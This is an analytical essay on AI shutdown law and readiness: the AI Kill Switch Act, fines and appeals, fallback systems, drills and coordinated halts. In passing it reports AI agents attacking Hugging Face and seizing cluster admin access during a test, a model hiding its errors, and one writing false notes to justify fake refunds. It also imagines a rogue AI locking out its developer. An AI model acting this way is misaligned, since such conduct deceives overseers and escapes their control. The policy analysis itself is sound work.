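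The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the shutdown of Fable 5. The bill's text supports neither half of that claim well. The government's case against Fable 5 rested on a reported jailbreak, and the bill counts a jailbreak only if it leads to a covered incident. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part in it. The breach gave the sponsors a strong argument for their bill, but they had apparently written the exclusion before they knew about the breach.

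Tests are excluded for a good reason: developers might test less if every alarming result could lead to a government shutdown. If the exclusion applied only to behaviour that stays inside the test environment, it would still protect developers who test, and the law would cover attacks on outsiders that happen during a test.

An emergency power matters most when a developer refuses to act. Even a clearer text would have changed little in July, because OpenAI had stopped the test before it knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

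### Appeals and fines

A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable. It would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would then check, for example by inspecting the site.

The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill does not specify whether the court could suspend the order while it considered the case.

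A mistaken order could therefore last a week before DHS had to reply, which is a long time for customers with no fallback. But suspending the order during an appeal would also be risky, because a dangerous AI could spend that week copying itself or getting into more systems. The bill's larger omission is that it lets only the company appeal. A hospital that could show that the order was about to cause deaths would have no right under the bill to challenge it, even though much of C would fall on its patients.

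Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company with more annual revenue than that would still take in more than it had to pay. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, or roughly $36 million a day.

Revenue overstates what a company gains by staying online, because running the models costs money. If a company spends 60% of its revenue on running them, as the bankrupt developer did in the earlier example, it keeps 40%. The fine then exceeds its daily gain until its revenue passes about $18 billion a year ($7.3 billion/0.4). Staying online also keeps customers who might otherwise switch to a rival for good, which lowers that threshold.

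A fixed fine becomes weaker as companies grow, but the EU's maximum fine rises with company size because it is set at 3% of annual revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the American fine. Congress could keep its fine from weakening by also basing it on a percentage of revenue.

Besides the fine, a defiant company would risk court action. The bill lets the Attorney General ask a court to enforce the order, and executives who ignore a court can go to jail. The fine matters most for a company that expects the government to back down before going to court, since that company may treat the fine as a business expense.

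Penalties for other violations, such as failing to maintain the off switch, have a lower cap of $2 million a day. That is enough to worry the smallest companies the bill covers, which earn about $1.4 million a day.

### The case for the bill and the objections to it

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, argues that no law now guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. That is a fair description of American law. Developers have such controls, but nobody outside the companies can require them. According to DW, the developers' existing safety commitments are voluntary and do not require a kill switch.

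Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that the requirement would help the industry because "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He thinks developers who can stop their agents will win customers that others can't. If he is right, most developers would build good off switches without a law. His argument is therefore stronger evidence that compliance would cost developers little than that the law is needed.

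Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. People who want an off switch may still object when someone uses it, so the poll is weak evidence of how the public would react to a costly shutdown.

The AI Kill Switch Act clearly specifies who would use a kill switch, which is one of the questions Klaassen and Frazier raised. It is much vaguer about when the switch would be used, because it defines loss of control broadly.

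A rival Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and would let the company decide when to use it. This avoids the danger of a reckless official ordering a shutdown, but it leaves the decision to the party that would lose the most income from one.

Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried on 16 September to speed his bill through the Senate using a process that required every senator's consent. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Paul's concern about breadth applies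 less to the House bill, whose revenue threshold would exempt nearly every medical practice. But doctors could still lose their software if it ran on a model that DHS shut down.

#### Misuse by governments

A government could use a shutdown power, or threaten to use it, to punish a company it dislikes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a reasonable worry, since a judge found that the government had little evidence for the measures it took. The House bill has some protections, including a report to Congress and court review. But the officials the Secretary must consult all serve the same president, the report has no deadline, and the bill does not require DHS to show the company its evidence.

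Supporters can reply that the government already has such a power and has used it with fewer safeguards. In June it relied on export law, with no published standard. A statute that sets conditions would be an improvement if the government had to use it instead of export law. But the House bill leaves the export rules in place, so officials who could not prove a covered incident could try using those rules again.

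In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado proposes fairer rules under which the government would give written notice, allow the company time to fix the problem, and escalate only if that failed. The government would also have to show that rival models lack the same dangerous ability, since otherwise a shutdown sends users elsewhere without making anyone safer. In terms of the threshold rule, this means checking q, the chance that a stop prevents the loss. Her procedure suits a software flaw that a company can patch in a few weeks, but it would be too slow for an AI that was already breaking into other systems. She accepts that a credible risk of catastrophe could justify a global shutdown.

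Maldonado also worries about trust. Companies that fear a recall may tell the government less about the weaknesses they find. Foreign customers may turn to Chinese models with public weights, which no American official can switch off. Clear rules would reduce both problems, though a foreign government may be just as wary of relying on a model that Washington can stop lawfully as on one it can stop arbitrarily.

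#### New security holes

Attackers can also try to use any off switch. Slashdot notes that cybercriminals might target AI chips designed to stop working without a valid licence. A criminal who found a way in could disable every hospital that relied on those chips, or demand money not to.

The House bill carries less of this risk because DHS would have no switch of its own. It would send an order, and the company's staff would carry it out using controls that largely exist already in hosted services. A hacker who broke into DHS would still have to fool the company. But the company's controls would need strong protection, and they would become more valuable to an attacker as more customers came to depend on the model.

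The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the idea as science fiction. It describes a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and then attacks air traffic control. The scenario is less far-fetched than it was a year ago, because OpenAI's agents have since obtained full administrator access to a research cluster. It also shows a limit of the House bill. If an AI has locked out its developer, ordering the developer to shut it down achieves little, and someone else has to cut the power or the network. SB 1047 provided for a switch at cloud companies for such cases, but the House bill covers a cloud company only if it offers a large model to customers and earns enough from doing so.

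#### Models with public weights

Because nobody can recall a model with public weights, Maldonado concludes that the best time to intervene is before publication. Neither the House bill nor Kennedy's would intervene then. The House bill would require DHS, when it updates the definitions, to consider how companies make weights available. The bill could also cover an American cloud company that earned $500 million by running a model with public weights for customers. DHS could then stop the hosted copies, which may be the ones most businesses use. This would not affect people who ran the model on their own machines or most users of foreign services.

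This gap is serious, but it doesn't justify having no law. The most capable models have not been published, and they are some months ahead of the best published ones. A shutdown power limited to hosted models would therefore cover the systems most likely to do something new and dangerous. The lead is short, though, so stopping a hosted model might only delay a threat until someone published an equally capable one.

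### Where the bills stand

At the end of November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast. His party elected him chair of its House caucus on 18 November, which gives him more influence from January.

The main obstacle is a lack of Republican support. WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that Kennedy said there was "no appetite in my caucus" for regulating AI. Members of both parties expected no action in September, even though the heads of several AI companies had just called for a slowdown. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, as saying Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". If he is right, Congress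 will probably write its shutdown law in a hurry after an accident.

As introduced, another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. That would block part of what Newsom is considering, although those areas do not obviously include an off switch. One of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would let states keep stricter rules.

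### Who has to be ready for a shutdown

When DHS writes its rules under the House bill, it must consider the risk that stopping an AI could disrupt critical infrastructure. It must also consider requiring companies to be able to move work that depends on a model to a backup system or an earlier version, as part of a graduated response. But the bill doesn't require the rules to address either point.

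The bill does not require customers to prepare for a shutdown. It guarantees them only a notice that one is happening, and only "to the extent practicable". TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a sudden order could interrupt a business without a backup model ready.

No clause requires a rehearsal either. The bill's only inspection comes after an order, to check that the company obeyed. Companies would have to "maintain" the ability to shut down, and DHS might interpret that to include regular tests of the switch. But those tests would show only that the model stops, not what happens next, unless customers took part.

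The bill would have changed little for the six hospitals in the earlier example, because they and their supplier each already had a working switch. Under the bill, the model's attempt to hide its errors at another hospital would probably have counted as a covered incident, and DHS could then have ordered the supplier to stop the model everywhere. The director would have received a notice, but she would still have had neither her old software nor her pharmacists.

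The Secretary might even have been worse off. When one group of hospitals stops its AI, ambulances can take patients to a neighbour. If the neighbour uses the same model, a national order also closes the neighbour's emergency department that night. C for the whole country is then larger than the sum of what each hospital would lose by stopping alone. The Secretary would know this or soon hear it from the hospitals, and would want stronger evidence before giving the order.

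European users have slightly more to do in advance. They must train the people who oversee high-risk systems to watch the AI and intervene, but those people may still be unable to do the AI's work themselves. The Act also mentions backup plans as one way for suppliers to make a system robust, but does not require them.

Lawmakers probably left customers out because it is much easier to regulate a few developers than thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies, all of which would object to the expense. DHS could not cover customers under the House bill, because the department's rules would bind only the companies that supply the AI. The regulators that already supervise hospitals, banks and power grids would be more likely to require customers to keep a fallback.

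## How a switch can be kept usable

Shutdown laws mostly ensure that somebody can stop an AI. Whether anyone would stop it depends more on how hospitals, banks and other users have prepared. Some preparations lower the cost of stopping, C, and others leave people with less to decide in a crisis. All of them cost something, and most of the evidence for them comes from other industries.

### Stopping in steps

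A full stop is often more than the danger requires. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list what a developer can do as long as it still controls access to its model:

- block particular users, or serve only an approved list
- limit how many requests the model answers
- remove functions, such as the ability to act without approval
- forbid risky uses
- withdraw the model

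They treat these as options to choose from, not steps in a fixed order. The approved list could do the most to lower C, because ambulance services and power companies could keep the model while everyone else lost it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a similar sequence, from slowing requests to closing a whole platform, and rates it as usable today but weaker against people who retrain a model to get around its safeguards.

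Suppose a payments firm uses an AI model to spot fraud and approve refunds. At 9:00 on Monday, the supplier warns that the model has approved fake refunds at another firm and written false notes to justify them. Managers put the chance of the same fault in their own system at 5%. If the fault is there and nobody intervenes, it will cost £10 million a day. A graduated shutdown might go like this:

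| Time | Step | Cost of restrictions per day | Share of the loss prevented | Worth adding if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:10 | Suspend a few hundred shops with unusual refunds | £10,000 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Monday 9:40 | Have staff approve all refunds | £70,000 | 60% | 1.5% |
| Monday 15:00 | Cap the payments the model can clear each hour | £150,000 | 70% | 8% |
| Monday 19:00 | Go back to last year's model | £400,000 | 85% | 17% |
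| Tuesday 12:00 | Stop using AI and apply fixed fraud rules | £1 million | 95% | 60% |

The last column shows the threshold probability for each step, which is its extra cost divided by the extra loss it prevents. Having staff approve refunds adds £60,000 a day and prevents another 40% of the £10 million loss, so its threshold is 1.5% (£60,000/£4 million).

At 5%, the firm should take only the first two steps. Its expected loss is then £270,000 a day, compared with £500,000 if it does nothing and just over £1 million if it stops using AI. If stopping AI use entirely were the only option, the firm would be better off doing nothing.

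On Monday afternoon, engineers find false notes in the firm's own records. The chance of a fault rises to 30%, which justifies the cap and the use of last year's model. On Tuesday morning, they find that last year's model writes false notes too, so the firm stops using both models.

By then the restrictions have cost about £320,000 and the fake refunds about £3.7 million. A full stop at 9:10 on Monday would have cost about £1.7 million. Given what the managers knew, they were still right to move in steps, because 19 in 20 such warnings would be false. But if a fault is real, every hour spent on smaller steps is expensive, and a firm that dreads a full stop can keep finding another one to try first.

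Partial restrictions can also fail. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a developer considers keeping its model on for approved customers but decides against it because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. AI agents are even harder to restrict. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) identifies six places where people can halt an agent, including the model, the agent's tools, the servers and the power supply, and different companies usually control them. An agent that loses one tool may try another. Perez therefore wants all the companies needed to stop an agent to be bound by a shared plan before it goes into use.

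### What takes over the work

The firm could stop using AI on Tuesday only because it had kept its fixed fraud rules. Without them, turning off the AI would have halted all payments. If that cost £12 million a day, stopping would have been worse than the fault.

| Fallback | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An older model | Little, if the developer keeps it running | It has the same fault |
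| A second supplier's model | Another contract, and testing everything twice | It has the same fault, or too little capacity for everyone who switches |
| Ordinary software | Maintenance | It goes out of date, or cannot handle unusual cases |
| Trained staff | Wages and regular practice | There are too few of them, or they are too slow |

Some work also needs a fallback that starts immediately. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of driving, where another system has to take over safely after the AI stops.

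AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so the best rival model may be one of the fallbacks most likely to repeat the mistakes of the model it replaces.

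*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such results depend heavily on which models and questions researchers choose, and on how much agreement they expect from independent models.

Wrong answers in a quiz are also weak evidence about dangerous behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's simulations are more relevant, because other companies' models behaved much as Mythos 5 did.

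Switching to a rival's model is less useful if that model might have the same fault. Suppose switching costs 2, and L is 100 and q is 0.8, as in the earlier examples. Switching is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 2.5%. If there is a 60% chance that the rival's model has the same fault, this threshold rises to 6.25%. Users should therefore test a fallback model for the fault before relying on it, and essential services need at least one fallback that uses no AI.

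### Rehearsed outages

A fallback that nobody has practised with may be useless. As Hurricane Sandy approached in October 2012, the New York Stock Exchange planned to close its trading floor and trade only electronically. Many brokers had not fully tested the arrangement and objected, so the exchange shut for two days instead. US regulators later required exchanges to make key members take part in yearly tests of the exchanges' backup systems.

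Google has used deliberate outages to prevent dependence from building up. Its internal system Chubby failed so rarely that other teams built services that could not run without it. Google's engineers responded by switching Chubby off in any quarter when it had been too reliable, which exposed these dependencies soon after teams created them. This practice is probably the most useful precedent for AI, since a hospital may not notice that a ward depends on a model until the model stops.

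Drills teach less when people know what is coming. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots handled emergencies well when these came up as in training, but much less consistently when they came as a surprise. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues found that pilots who had practised with varied, unpredictable problems coped better with a surprise than pilots who had practised with predictable ones.

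The conditions of a test matter too. Power companies regularly test the generators that would restart the grid after a total blackout. During the February 2021 freeze in Texas, more than half of the state's 28 such generators failed or lost output at some point. Tests in milder weather had not shown how they would perform in the emergency most likely to require them.

Many hospitals have backup procedures for computer failures, but staff don't always follow them. In 2018, Ethan Larsen and colleagues examined 76 US patient-safety reports connected with such failures. In 46% of them, the hospital had no backup procedure or staff had not followed it.

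These cases are good evidence that drills find faults, but they don't show how much harm drills prevent. An AI drill would be most informative if it came without warning, on a busy day, and nobody could opt out. The last condition matters because METR's volunteers held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. A hospital could limit the danger to patients by starting with one ward and adding staff. A ward that worked at half speed for four hours a month would lose about 0.3% of its output.

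### Rules that require an exit plan

Financial regulators have gone furthest in making customers prepare. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must explain how the firm would move the work to another supplier or back in-house without disrupting its business. Firms must test these exit plans, and they must test their continuity plans at least once a year.

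In Britain, a supplier that the Treasury has designated a critical third party must be ready to end its service in an orderly way, help customers move elsewhere and rehearse a major incident with some of them. Under separate rules, British banks must decide how long each important service could be down before the harm became intolerable, and be able to stay within that limit.

These rules require staff time, testing and sometimes a second contract. They are also too new for anyone to know how well the plans would work. US banks' rejected living wills show that a plan can exist for years without being good enough.

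The rules have a larger gap for AI. Perez finds that existing continuity rules do not require a firm to be able to provide its service without AI. A plan to switch to another frontier model would satisfy them. Regulators could close the gap by asking firms to run each critical function without any frontier model for, say, three days.

### Limits on AI where nothing can replace it

A stricter approach is to keep AI out of a function until a fallback exists. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that people should never deploy an AI in a way that creates dependencies that prevent a safe shutdown. If such a dependency appears, the AI should stop safety-relevant work until people can shut it down safely again. O'Brien and colleagues think that for decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, limiting AI's role may be safer than relying on a fallback.

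Under this rule, the six hospitals in the earlier example could not have scrapped their old ordering software until something else could take over. The rule is easiest to apply to a new system. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many users depended on either.

Waiting for a fallback means losing whatever good the AI would have done in the meantime. If an AI would save ten lives a year, a six-month wait means about five more deaths. The wait may still be worthwhile, but a regulator who ignores those deaths will set the limit too strictly. The rule could also fail slowly if a hospital has a fallback when it installs the AI and then lets it decay.

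A milder limit would restrict how much of an industry's work any one model does. If a model doing 20% of the work stopped, the others would need a quarter more capacity to replace it, compared with two-thirds more for a model doing 40%. The limit would make it easier to stop one model, but not to stop all of them at once.

### Triggers agreed beforehand

People can also decide in advance what evidence will lead to a stop and who will order it. Schelling argued that an early commitment can make a threat believable. It also spares the person on duty from weighing everything at once. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a model starts giving strange answers in the middle of the night. An automatic limit cuts off all but essential users, and the head of the night shift then stops the model completely without waking the chief executive, because the company's plan allows it.

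Permission to use a switch may not be enough to get people to use it. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may use, and he died ten days later. The cost of stopping the escalator was close to zero, so lowering C will not remove every kind of hesitation. Toyota's factories go beyond permission by making it part of workers' jobs to pull a cord when they see a problem.

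Stock markets show how automatic triggers can work or go wrong. US exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls by 7%, and again at 13%. The 7% trigger halted trading four times in March 2020, and the market reopened each time. In January 2016, China introduced a similar rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in four days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before the next halt, and regulators suspended the rule that week.

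The Chinese thresholds were so close together that the pause served as a warning to get out. An AI trigger could have a similar effect if customers who expected a stop all moved to the same rival at once and overloaded it. Wider gaps between steps would give people more time to react, and approved lists would give essential users less reason to panic.

### Proposals for a coordinated halt

Some researchers want governments to be able to halt the development of more dangerous AI before anyone comes to depend on it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should preserve this option even if they don't want to use it now. Under his plan, governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, gather AI chips in monitored data centres and restrict research that would undermine the ban. People could keep using existing models, so C would be much lower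 than in a shutdown, though not zero, because companies are spending heavily on data centres expecting further progress.

Timing matters because training a model is easier to police than running one. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. After someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to watch even small groups of chips, and a developer could not prove that it had deleted every copy. Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of a halt. He thinks society's dependence on AI is difficult to reverse, and doubts that anyone would recognise the point of no return in time.

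Much of the technology for halting dangerous AI is unfinished. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate 35 measures that could support a halt. They see no technical obstacle to 15 of them, such as inspecting data centres. Another 12 need significant work, and 8 lack even working prototypes. If a rogue AI had spread to ordinary computers, the remaining options would include cutting off parts of the power grid and using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area. Barnett and colleagues are unsure that even these would work, and the cost of shutdown would be enormous.

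*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that countries start with openness and trust-building and work up to a full halt, as past arms control agreements have done. A halt might become harder to maintain over time. In Gan's mathematical model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that secretly broke the agreement could catch up with the frozen frontier sooner and leave others less time to respond. With one set of assumed numbers, cooperation can last 18.9 months. The figure is illustrative, but it suggests that a halt needs either a plan for using the time or controls on new chips.

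### The price of readiness and the risk of abuse

A fallback costs money every day, even if the emergency never comes. Suppose the payments firm spends £2 million a year on its old software and trained staff, which cut the cost of a full stop from £12 million to £1 million a day. If it needs a five-day stop once every ten years, the fallback saves an average of £5.5 million a year. If it needs one every fifty years, the average saving is only £1.1 million a year, less than the firm spends on the fallback, so it would do better to drop it.

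That calculation leaves out two benefits. Stopping costs less with a fallback, so the firm can act on weaker warnings. The firm can also use the fallback during ordinary outages, which AI services now have often. But a second AI supplier would be enough for most outages, so outages give a firm little reason to keep staff who can work without AI.

Competition makes this worse, because a rival that drops its fallback saves £2 million a year and can charge less, while much of the harm from a failed shutdown would fall on other people. A rule that binds the whole industry removes that advantage, at least within one country. For developers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a mutual insurance club like the ones shipowners use. The club would pay part of a member's losses if that member had to withdraw a model, and it would need strict rules to keep careless developers from relying on careful ones.

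Making it easier to stop AI also makes mistaken stops more likely, but total harm can still fall if each mistake does less harm. The monitor in the earlier example wrongly flagged about 178 safe systems out of 1,000. If stopping each one did 20 units of harm, stopping them all would do 3,560 units. If fallbacks cut the harm to 0.5 units each, the total would be 89.

This reply fails if a government wants to hurt a company. Once customers can leave in an afternoon, a short, unjustified stop does the public little harm but could ruin the developer, and few people would protest. Perez would require emergency orders to give reasons, spare other users as far as possible and expire quickly unless officials showed again that the orders were necessary. Each order would also state what had to happen before the system could return, and those affected could ask for a prompt review. The AI Kill Switch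 Act allows the company a review but sets no expiry date or conditions for restarting.

Criminals could also abuse a switch that is easy to use. Perez therefore wants systems to check that a stop command is genuine and that its sender is authorized to give it, using a mechanism that the AI cannot disable. These checks take time, so a company might let one employee pause a single function but require two to stop everything.

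### Signs that leverage is still usable

A regulator or a board of directors could keep track of usable leverage with four measurements. For the six hospitals, they might look like this:

| Measurement | Without a fallback | With the old software and monthly practice |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop the AI | Under 5 minutes | Under 5 minutes |
| Time to restore the work by other means | Unknown, but longer than a weekend | 1 hour |
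| Critical functions with a tested fallback | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Last drill | Never | Last month |

The hospitals' quarterly test of the switch covered only the top row, which is the same in both columns.

The time to stop the AI has to be shorter than the time it would need to do serious damage. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. The time to restore service has to be shorter than patients or customers can safely wait, as in the British rules for banks. The date of a drill means little without a record of who took part and whether they knew it was coming, since a hospital could hold every drill at 3:00 on a Sunday morning, when few staff are there.

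Many organisations may fail on the first measurement. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that in about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. When people had a chance to stop an AI agent but did not, they usually lacked the technical means. For economic and social harms, they more often lacked the legal authority. Fallbacks alone would not have given them either.

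Few rules call for any of these figures. Of the 40 AI laws, policies and standards that Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop or when to restart. Under its internal standard, Microsoft does ask its developers to describe how they would reverse a release and how long the reversal would take to reach every user. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a US bill introduced in September, would have the national standards institute write guidelines for controlling AI agents, according to *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026). Those guidelines could include time to restore as well as time to stop.

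Regulators would learn most from changes over time. If a hospital's time to restore grew from an hour to a day while its time to stop stayed at five minutes, its leverage would be shrinking even though every test of the switch succeeded.
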